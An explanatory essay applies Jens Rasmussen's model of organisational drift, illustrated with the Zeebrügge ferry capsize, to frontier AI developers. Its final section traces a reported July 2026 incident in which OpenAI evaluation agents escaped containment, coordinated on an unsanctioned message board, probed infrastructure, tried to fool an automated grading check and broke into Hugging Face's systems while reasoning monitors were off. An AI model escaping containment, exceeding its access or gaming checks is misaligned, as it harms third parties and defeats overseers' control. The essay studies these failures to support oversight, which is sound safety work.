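# Rasmussen's model of drift towards unsafe operation, applied to competing AI developers

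## Rasmussen's model of how organisations drift towards accidents

Rasmussen's model of drift is a theory of how large accidents happen in organisations that run hazardous processes. Jens Rasmussen, who developed it, was a Danish safety researcher who studied industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that companies under pressure to save money and effort move towards the limit of safe operation, in steps that seem reasonable to the people taking them, and that eventually an ordinary error takes them past it. Rasmussen considered this movement the main cause of such accidents, and thought it was missing from the usual explanation, which is a coincidence of technical faults and human errors. He called the movement migration, though it is more commonly called drift. His cases were the gas leak at Bhopal, the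 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the capsizing of a ferry outside Zeebrugge.

Frontier developers, the companies that compete to train and release AI models at or near the highest capability available, are a natural place to try the model because they work under commercial pressure on a technology that changes faster than the law. Finding out whether they are drifting requires evidence about the companies themselves. Rasmussen warned against carrying conclusions over from one industry to another, because an analyst has to study the hazard, the people who control it and the information they have afresh for each type of system.

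### Six levels above one hazardous process

In Rasmussen's model, safety is the control task of keeping a dangerous process, such as a reactor or a loaded ship, within limits where it does no harm. The paper's first figure arranges the people who share this task in six levels, with the hazardous process underneath.

| Level | What it passes down | What it passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | (top level; public opinion reaches it from outside) |
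| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Company | Company policy | Incident reports |
| Management | Plans | Operations reviews |
| Staff | Action | Logs and work reports |
| Work | Direct handling of the process | Observations and data |

Rasmussen writes the word "judgment" beside every level from government down to staff. A law settles very little about a particular piece of equipment, such as a pump, so regulators turn it into rules for a kind of workplace, a company turns those rules into policy for its own equipment, and managers turn the policy into plans. At each step, someone has to fill in details that the level above could not know.

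Four outside stresses act on the stack. Shifts in the political climate and public awareness affect government and regulators. Market conditions and financial pressure affect the company, changes in competence and education affect managers and staff, and rapid technological change affects the work itself. Management structures change more slowly than technology, and legislation changes more slowly still. In the United States, regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules.

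Competition can also weaken the bodies that supervise companies. From studies of tanker and ferry accidents, Rasmussen concluded that the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had "neutralised" the insurers and national administrations that were supposed to restrain shipowners. Owners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify ships, and together the owners and societies did not keep legislators adequately informed.

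Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, compare two weapons to show what kind of control could work under such conditions. A gunner with conventional artillery computes the shell's path in advance, allowing for wind and the target's movement, and the shell misses if anything changes after firing. A homing missile tracks the target and keeps correcting its course. Detailed rules written in advance are like the artillery shot in that they work well as long as conditions stay as the planner foresaw. A fast-changing industry needs continuous feedback, which depends on measurement. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For each person whose actions affect the hazard, an analyst should therefore ask what that person is trying to achieve, whether they can see the actual state of the process, whether they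 know how it responds to their actions, and whether they will put safety first when that means giving something else up.

The same reasoning applies to how governments write law. A prescriptive law lists what a company must do, while a performance-based law states the required result and lets the company choose the method. People who know the context then work out the detailed rules. American employers, for example, have a general, performance-based duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The public worried that such duties were too loose and too hard to enforce, and governments typically responded by requiring companies to document how they meet them and disclose the documents.

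### The operating point and its boundaries

Rules do not fully determine behaviour. Every job leaves choices about means and timing, and instructions usually cover one task in isolation, while workers handle several at once. Civil servants can disrupt work without striking just by following the rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice, which partly explains why accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen wanted a more abstract description of behaviour, similar to how thermodynamics describes a gas by its boundary conditions and the gradients of a field, rather than following each particle and collision as classical mechanics does.

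His third figure shows a field of this sort for an organisation. Each point in it represents a way of running the organisation, with a certain number of staff, amount of checking and pace of work. The operating point is the way the organisation actually works at a given time. Three boundaries enclose the field. The first is the boundary to economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot afford to continue. The second is the boundary to unacceptable workload, beyond which people cannot keep up with the work. The third is the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance", or safety boundary, beyond which operation can lead to an irreversible accident.

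Gradients are steady pressures that move the operating point in one direction. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the point away from economic failure. Workers move it away from overload, because people who repeat a task find easier ways of doing it. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the safety boundary, and nothing in the model as described so far pushes it back.

Working practices vary slightly as local conditions change and people try things out. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian movement, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. On its own, the variation would have no overall direction. Under the two gradients, however, changes that save money or effort are more likely to last than changes that require more of either, so the operating point drifts towards the safety boundary without anybody deciding to move it there.

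The last elements of the figure show the effects of safety work. Campaigns for a "safety culture" create a counter-gradient, a steady pressure away from the safety boundary. They also give the people in charge a belief about where that boundary lies. In the figure, this perceived boundary is some way inside the real one, and Rasmussen labels the strip between them "error margin".

The error margin differs from the safety margin, which is the distance between the operating point and the safety boundary. Put everything on a line that runs towards danger, with the operating point at *x*, the perceived boundary at *p* and the safety boundary at *b*. Then

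safety margin = *b* − *x* = (*p* − *x*) + (*b* − *p*).

The term *p* − *x* is the room that managers think they have, and *b* − *p* is the error margin. If an organisation works right up to its perceived boundary, *p* − *x* is zero and the error margin is the only safety margin left. If managers place the boundary too far out, *b* − *p* is negative, and they can cross into danger while believing that they still have room. Rasmussen did not draw that case. His figure also has no numbers or units, so anyone simulating the model has to supply the strength of each gradient and the size of the random steps.

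### Why defence in depth can decay unseen

Designers of hazardous systems usually use defence in depth, which means having several independent safeguards so that one failure alone does no harm. Rasmussen saw that this has a drawback, because when someone disables or skips one safeguard, no harm follows and nobody may notice.

Suppose three independent safeguards each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. All three then fail together once in a million times. If one lapses altogether, the other two fail together once in ten thousand times. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but the people on shift see no change because the two remaining safeguards still catch almost everything.

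The problem is worse when different people maintain different safeguards. Whether a mechanic can safely skip a check depends on whether an inspector in another department is still doing hers, and he usually can't tell. If she stops, that moves his safety boundary. Judging by what they can see, each may be right that their own shortcut is harmless as long as the other safeguards hold.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but pressure to save money affects all of them at once. Rasmussen therefore expects defences to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. Investigators often conclude that the conditions for an accident were already in place and only a trigger was missing. Rasmussen argues further that if somebody had prevented the particular slip that set it off, another slip would very likely have done so later. Measuring accidents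 is therefore a poor way to monitor such a system. In nuclear power, where the acceptable accident rate is far too low to learn from, operators are supposed to verify each defence separately while the plant runs.

### The Zeebrügge ferry disaster

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrügge in Belgium for Dover in good weather with its bow doors open. It carried about 459 passengers and a crew of 80. It passed the outer mole at 18.24 and capsized four minutes later. The British government's summary of the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the number of deaths at 193. The formal investigation in 1987 had confirmed 188 of them.

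The man responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his quarters and did not wake at the call to harbour stations. Rasmussen and Svedung studied the court's report to find out how so much could depend on him. They presented their findings as an AcciMap, a diagram that traces an accident through decisions at every level.

The trouble started with the route, because the ferry was built for Dover and Calais, where the berths could load both car decks. Zeebrügge had a single-level berth, and at high tide the ramp reached the upper deck only if the crew flooded ballast tanks to lower the bow. The high-capacity pumps did not serve those tanks. A chief engineer complained that pumping took about half the normal passage time and asked for better pumps, but a director thought he was exaggerating. So the ferry went to sea that evening with her bow about 0.8 metres low. She was also some 250 tons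 heavier than her builders had estimated, and freight vehicles carried an average excess load of about 13 per cent. Her officers did not routinely read her draught, the depth of hull under water, and entered fictitious figures in the log.

The crew were also under time pressure. Tight schedules at Dover made the ships late into Zeebrügge, and the company told officers in a memorandum that "sailing late out of Zeebrügge isn't on". The officer in charge of loading could have stayed on the car deck for about three minutes to watch the doors close, but officers normally went to the bridge instead so that the ship could leave as soon as loading finished. A general instruction made the loading officer responsible for seeing that the doors were secure, but the crew had come to read it as a duty to see that someone was at the controls. That evening the second officer heard the chief officer giving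 orders over the radio and assumed that the chief officer had taken over the responsibility. The bosun, the last man to leave the deck, saw nobody at the doors but did not close them because that had never been part of his duty. Standing orders required the captain to treat the absence of a report as a sign that the ship was ready for sea. He received no report and did not ask for one.

Once outside, the ship accelerated to 18 knots. Officers testified that they usually held the speed down when the bow was low, trying to keep the water below the top of the bow spade. Tests later showed that 18 knots raised a wave two metres above that level. Water poured on to the car deck. On an open deck, water runs to the low side and deepens the tilt, and the ship lurched perhaps 30 degrees before she capsized.

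Much of the model fits this accident. The memorandum is written evidence of a cost gradient, and the guessed draughts and lenient reading of the door instruction are what an effort gradient produces. Four people could have stopped the ship from leaving with her doors open, and each had some reason to think someone else had made sure they were closed. Earlier incidents also support the claim that the conditions for an accident were already in place and needed only a trigger. On at least five occasions, one of the company's ships had gone to sea with a bow or stern door open. Managers knew about some of these and did not warn the other captains.

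Other parts fit less well. The causal tree in the 1997 paper shows added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers contributing to "impaired stability" and so to the capsize, but Rasmussen and Svedung report that the court found overloading had not caused it. More important, Rasmussen says of Zeebrügge that the decision-makers, each busy in a separate department, could hardly see the whole picture. Several captains had seen much of it and had written to management. One asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and the comments that came back included the question of whether officers needed a light to tell them that the deck storekeeper was awake and sober. Another captain warned that passenger numbers went far beyond the ship's life-saving capacity. The measuring channel existed and people used it, but the directors at the top did not act. Rasmussen does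 list commitment among the things to examine, but a failure of commitment is different from being unable to see the problem.

Not every organisation under strain drifts towards accidents. Rasmussen cites field studies of aircraft carriers by Gene Rochlin and colleagues, who attributed the ships' high reliability to constant learning and self-organisation and unexpectedly found that rapid staff turnover helped. At the busiest times the crews' jobs overlapped a great deal, which protected them against errors. The *Herald* also had rapid turnover. Thirty deck officers served on her between late September 1986 and early January 1987, and her captain complained of a serious loss of continuity. Rapid turnover can therefore accompany either safety or decay. Migration is only a tendency, and a single disaster cannot show how often organisations resist it.

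### Three remedies, and why one is preferred

Rasmussen expects people to use up most of the gain from the most obvious remedy, which is to widen the safety margin with better brakes or stronger barriers. Studies of anti-lock brakes, and of separate bicycle paths in Copenhagen, had found that road users adapted their behaviour in ways that offset the improvement. The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such findings by "risk homeostasis", the idea that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to a level they accept. Rasmussen thought the mechanism was more direct, with drivers feeling how the car handles and settling close to the point where they would lose control, without weighing anything as abstract as risk. A driver who has adapted to an improvement is worse off than before if the redesigned system leaves less room for recovery or loses control more abruptly.

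This evidence concerns road users, so applying it to companies, which have budgets and boards, is an analogy. The analogy is plausible because a company with more safety margin than it thinks it needs can trade the excess for speed or savings.

Awareness campaigns instead supply the counter-gradient, and Rasmussen credited this empirical approach with the high level of industrial safety already reached. But a campaign holds the operating point back only while it lasts, whereas the pressures of cost and effort are a constant part of the work. The struggle for a good safety culture will therefore "never end", as Rasmussen put it, and he doubted that more of this approach would bring significant further improvement.

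Rasmussen put most hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible. This means identifying the limits explicitly, showing them to the people who work near them, and letting those people learn to cope there. He argued for this on economic as well as safety grounds. An organisation that knows where the boundary lies can work closer to it, and this may be safer than relying on a large compulsory margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

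The proposal depends on somebody being able to find the boundary, which can be difficult. For power stations and chemical plants, engineers can derive the conditions of safe operation by predictive analysis. For less structured work, Rasmussen called this "still a research issue" in 1997. He also held that the method has to suit the hazard, so where accidents are too rare and too destructive to learn from, people must find the boundary by analysis in advance. Learning to cope at the boundary is also harder in such cases. People cannot practise crossing a limit when the crossing cannot be undone, the way drivers can practise skids in an empty car park, so experience has to come from simulations and near misses.

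Three years later Rasmussen and Svedung still emphasised making boundaries visible, but added that the pressures pushing decision-makers towards those boundaries must also be counteracted. The Zeebrügge accident suggests why this was needed. An indicator light on the bridge would have shown the captain that the doors were open, but management had already refused to install one.

### Related ideas and some terms from AI

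Three other accounts of gradual failure are often discussed alongside Rasmussen's. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, introduced the term normalization of deviance for the process by which a group comes to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad followed. She describes a change in the group's beliefs, which in Rasmussen's model is mainly a movement of the perceived boundary, whereas his gradients can move the operating point even when nobody's beliefs have changed. Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from a 1994 case in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Practical drift is the slow separation of local practice from written procedure, which is harmless until separate units suddenly have to rely on each other to follow the rules. Sidney Dekker's drift into failure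 draws on complexity theory and emphasises interactions between an organisation's parts, which can lead to disaster even while each part works much as intended.

A frontier developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold in the framework is a level of ability, for example in cyberattack, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The developer also publishes system cards, each describing a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards.

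## Mapping the levels from government to AI agents

To map Rasmussen's levels onto an AI company, an analyst must first identify the hazardous process, because each person's place on the map depends on how they can affect it. Rasmussen was thinking of physical processes that injure people or damage property when someone loses control of them. At a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent is a running model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well at chosen tasks. The model can work as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by writing code, running programs and using websites. An agent can do damage while the company is still training or testing it, so the map has to cover the company's internal work as well as its products.

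### The levels for one developer

At OpenAI, for example, engineers launch training runs and build the software that confines agents, while evaluators test what each model can do. They see the most of the process, through logs, test scores and transcripts, though no team can read everything that agents produce. Above them, the research managers who divide computing time between projects and the product managers who plan releases mostly see summaries.

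Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that warnings fail to reach leaders. They call this "structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for the way an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Part of their evidence is that safety researchers have left several frontier developers and publicly complained that products came before safety. These departures show disagreement about priorities, but they don't show that leaders lacked information, because leaders may have heard the warnings and overruled them. Managers at the company that owned the *Herald* had also received warnings from captains.

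At OpenAI, the company level consists of the board, the executives under Sam Altman and investors such as Microsoft. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company's charter, which expresses concern about AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The people who hold that concern also have to keep the company in business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a startup can lose its investors if its revenue doesn't grow as promised, so its owners and managers have to worry about the firm's survival as well as its market share. The paper argues that both pressures reduce the care firms take over unlikely disasters.

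Rasmussen's level for regulators and associations includes bodies with very different powers. The European Union's AI Office can enforce law. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but relies largely on developers for access, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework. All of them depend heavily on what developers disclose.

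Congress, the White House, state legislatures and the EU's lawmaking institutions make up the top level. Rasmussen noted that governments give safety a high priority but also care about employment and the trade balance. Barkett and colleagues add that governments have described AI capability as a matter of national security and economic survival, so although governments are supposed to restrain the race, they also have reasons to speed it up.

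Some participants have no obvious place in a single chain of command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists suppliers, end users, affected communities and civil society organisations among those who can help manage AI risk.

### Questions for a release manager and a state official

Rasmussen's questions about objectives, information, competence and commitment can have very different answers for two people who deal with the same hazard. One is a manager preparing a model for release at an AI developer. The other works for a state agency that oversees developers, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious AI safety incidents under a 2025 state law. The answers given here are inferred from how such jobs are set up, and an analyst would need interviews to confirm them.

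Rasmussen held that an objective must reach people in a form that fits the actions they can take. The release manager has a date and a list of product requirements, but no equally concrete definition of "safe enough". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a stated tolerance, for example a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would turn this into paired thresholds, so that any model reaching a certain score on a test of dangerous ability must have safeguards of a certain measured strength. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as American aviation authorities do when they require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that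 had explicitly set a tolerance in this way. Without one, the manager has to judge what is acceptable while also trying to meet the date. The state official's objective is to protect the public, but the official can act only on the company and cannot change how a training run works.

The manager and the official differ even more in the information they get. The manager sees test results before release and can ask for further tests. But it is hard to judge whether a test score is acceptable when nobody has stated a tolerance, and much easier to see whether a release is on schedule. The official learns of trouble mainly when a company reports an incident. If a developer drops one of several safeguards and nothing goes wrong, it may have no incident to report, so the official can miss the loss of safety margin that Rasmussen thought most important.

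Rasmussen used "competence" to mean both formal knowledge and practical know-how, including a sense of what colleagues already know and so what they need to be told. The manager knows the product but may not know that another team's change has weakened a safeguard the release depends on. The official may know the law and emergency planning well but never have trained a model. Barkett and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because people gain the expertise to evaluate frontier systems by building them.

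Commitment covers both whether people have the right priorities and whether their daily work prompts them to think about risk at all. Rasmussen pointed out that markets, careers and financial forecasts run on shorter cycles than protection against major accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe AI organisations whose targets reward releases and growth and whose safety reviewers have no veto. A manager in such a company has good information and strong reasons to go ahead. If the difficulty is the reward for shipping, more test data would do little to help. A government official gains nothing from a launch but gets little information and gets it late, so the power to impose larger fines would be of little use without a way to tell when to use it.

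### How AI development differs from an industrial plant

Unlike a reactor or a ferry, an AI agent searches for ways to finish its task, and a safety control may be one of the obstacles. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation combined several software exploits, escaped their containment and compromised the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. In Rasmussen's model, outside pressures give direction to random variations, whereas an agent's search is already directed at finishing its task. An agent could therefore quickly discover a gap in a safeguard that workers might not find by chance for years.

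Agents can also affect the measurements that people use to control them, for instance by writing the progress reports that engineers read. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) allows for this kind of complication by placing AI on either side of a control loop. AI can be the controlled process, which people train and monitor, or the controller, which makes decisions from what it observes.

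Frontier developers now use AI both to do work and to supervise it. Their engineers have agents write code and run experiments, and some safeguards are models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. AI at the staff level thus supervises AI at the bottom. An automated monitor can read far more logs than a human team. But if the monitor and the agent are built on the same underlying model, they may share a weakness, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then understate the risk that both fail. Rasmussen's questions about information and competence apply fairly well to an automated monitor, but his question about commitment does not, because it concerned the priorities of managers with budgets and careers. Barrett and colleagues say that their own method does not yet fully cover controllers that combine people and AI, groups of agents, or systems that modify their own training.

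Another difference is who checks the work. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry separates the ship's designers, the shipyard, the shipowner and the society that certifies the ship, and several of the faults he marked on it are failures of communication between them, such as inadequate documentation from designers and inadequate guidance for captains. A frontier developer designs the model, runs it and assesses its dangers, so it may avoid some of these failures, but it also lacks an outside check. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. In both cases the company assesses its own product, but the comparison is weaker on how this came about, because the aviation regulator delegated authority it had long held, whereas most AI regulators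 are still acquiring theirs. Barkett and colleagues call the problem an "erosion" of independent oversight, although AI developers had little independent oversight to begin with.

They recommend that safety staff report through a separate chain and have the power to halt a release. Rasmussen expected that under performance-based law, the separate safety department would instead disappear and safety would become one criterion among others in everyday decisions. Campos and colleagues combine the two ideas by giving each risk a named owner and adding board oversight and an audit function that is independent of the people it challenges. Their design seems the safer choice for a company under strong commercial pressure, because a manager who weighs safety against a deadline is the person most exposed to that pressure.

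Finally, Rasmussen's figure shows one company, and rivals enter only as "changing market conditions". Even his shipping map, which mentions competition, has a single shipowner. There are few frontier developers, and a release by one changes the market for the others. Each therefore needs its own column on the map, from the company level down, with arrows between the columns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* warns that these links could produce a race to the bottom, in which models advance faster than safeguards, and proposes that developers coordinate on safety research. The links can also favour safety. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading experts are in such demand that they can move to a company they consider serious about safety.

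### Earlier work on AI and system safety

Much of the research applying this tradition to AI draws on Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer whose accident model, STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control across a hierarchy much like Rasmussen's. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, has four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, diagram who controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

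Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators used for storyboarding. They found that analysts can use its steps if they adapt them to opaque models, and that the method helps trace a harm to someone who could reduce it. None of their cases involved a frontier developer's internal work, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) addresses such companies and would include their internal roles and processes in the control hierarchy. Barrett and colleagues use the method to find ways people could lose control of an AI system, and leave open whether it would work for systems with general, human-level ability.

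Kroll and colleagues draw on past disasters to warn about poor perception of risk, bad incentives, permanent haste, suppressed bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the habit of passing responsibility down to operators. One of their cases is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank and then changed an assumption in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. A more hopeful example comes from software companies, where managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have and delay new features once it exceeds that amount.

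In the same paper, Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, arguing that harm comes from interactions within a whole system of people, organisations and technology. The July 2026 incident complicates this position because the agents' own behaviour was part of the hazard, as people who worry about risk from AI would expect. But how far the agents got also depended on their containment, the kind of factor that Kroll and colleagues want researchers to study.

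Direct uses of Rasmussen are more modest. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, take from him part of their definition of a socio-technical system, one in which people, organisations and technology depend on each other. They start from the standard description of risk as a list of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*, and add a term for how well the people, the organisation and the AI system fit together:

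*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

*STA* (socio-technical alignment) is greater than 0 and at most 2. Values below 1 reduce the risk and values above 1 increase it, as when a company puts speed before safety. The paper's example is an AI system that warns operators of a hydrogen leak during ship refuelling. The paper compares two designs without measuring *STA*, and it doesn't specify the interaction that the multiplication sign represents. The equation is therefore useful as a reminder to consider the organisation, but it cannot yet produce an estimate.

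*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) makes fuller use of the levels. It examines whether other parts of an organisation can use the work that one team does under the NIST framework, and whether that work reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

Barkett and colleagues come closest to Rasmussen's account of drift, though they reach it through Vaughan and Dekker. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX. They chose disasters that had been thoroughly investigated, so their cases show how drift works but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends in failure.

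The table sets out the levels for OpenAI. A rival developer would have its own version of the lower four rows and share much of the upper two.

| Level | Actors | Goals | Information | Pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Congress, White House, state legislatures, EU institutions | Public safety, growth, national security | Agency reports, testimony, news | Elections, lobbying, rivalry between countries |
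| Regulators and associations | EU AI Office, state agencies, UK AI Security Institute, NIST | Enforcing rules, testing models, setting standards | Company disclosures, incident reports, some tests of their own | Slow procedures, scarce expertise, reliance on developers |
| Company | Board, executives, investors | Leading models, revenue, stated safety mission | Internal summaries, accounts, rivals' releases | Race for market share, survival of the firm |
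| Management | Research and product managers | Capable models on schedule | Test summaries, project reports | Release dates, limited computing time |
| Staff | Engineers and evaluators, with AI doing part of the work | Working models, sound tests | Logs, scores, transcripts | Deadlines, more output than people can check |
| Work and hazardous process | Training runs and agents | Completing the task set by training or instructions | Prompts, files, results from tools | Training that rewards success at the task |

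## Tracing the July 2026 Hugging Face attack through the levels

Rasmussen and Svedung applied the levels to a single accident when they drew an AcciMap for the Zeebrügge ferry, and the same procedure works for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Guidelines for AcciMap analysis* (2009) describes an AcciMap as a layered diagram that arranges causes by how remote they are from the outcome. The accident goes at the bottom and government decisions at the top.

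### How to draw the map

1. Choose the critical event, the point at which people lost control of the hazard.
2. Add the conditions that allowed it. A condition belongs on the map if the accident would probably not have happened without it, or would have done much less damage.
3. Put each decision on the level of the person or body that made it.
4. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. For this case it helps to mark the arrows. An arrow is documented if somebody with access to the records states the connection, and inferred if the analyst has to supply it.
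5. For each decision, write down what the decision-maker could see at the time. This guards against hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one alert among many.

*Introduction to AcciMap* separates physical events from the actions, errors and misunderstandings of the people involved. An AI agent's behaviour could fit either category. The map below groups it with the physical events, as part of the hazardous process, because the purpose is to find what people could have changed.

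### The attack and its discovery

The critical event is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates it to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and use a weakness in software. Containment failed, and agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face's live systems. There they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

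*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and starts on 9 July. The dates differ because Hugging Face includes an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other companies' services.

The best figures on scale come from an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on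 GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made mistakes. The totals are still fairly reliable, because the investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that their set covered well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded how effective its safeguards were and how well it responded, so almost everything known about decisions inside the company comes from OpenAI's own account.

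Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack and that the company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July and later paused some training.

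That announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), credited OpenAI's security team with having "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure, that played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had meanwhile found an OpenAI address in its own investigation, so it might well have made the connection first.

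### How OpenAI set up and monitored the test

To measure the most that its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products and let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

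Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap. OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail, so the prompt did not encourage cheating. Collectively, the agents spent most of their effort trying to fool an automated check on the method they had used. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

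The research model's training may also have contributed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A review after the incident found that as one of the model's training runs went on, agents probed their infrastructure more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. OpenAI concludes only that the training may have made the model more likely to act this way during the test, so the link between the training and the attack is inferred.

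OpenAI already had monitors that scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors did not run on these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be generous, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour.

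The purpose of the test does not explain why no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. A filter that blocks attacks would spoil a measurement of how well a model can attack, but a monitor can work without blocking anything. With the filters off and no such monitor, OpenAI depended on containment and general security alerts.

### Warnings before the attack

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

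On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found, told the software's vendor about one of them, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

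According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or its significance. Responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. The problem could have looked to these leaders like an ordinary security fault, and a normal response to such a fault is to repair the service and resume work. Someone who also knew about the events of May and June would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out.

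Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a warning is a different failure from not acting on one. In June the warning reached people who understood where the activity came from and thought the run could continue. In July, by OpenAI's account, the full warning did not reach the people in charge. If that account is correct, the July failure is closer to structural secrecy than to the ferry directors' refusals. However, no outsider has checked the account, and it is the more comfortable explanation for senior managers.

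OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The promise suggests that the old rules were unclear, but it does not show that unclear rules caused the June advice or the July restart. The on-call staff may have known that they could stop the run. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart or describe the evidence that person had. Under the new procedure, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

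The three alerts at OpenAI all fell on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). The attack on Hugging Face also happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Thin weekend staffing may have slowed both companies, but we would need their duty rosters to confirm that.

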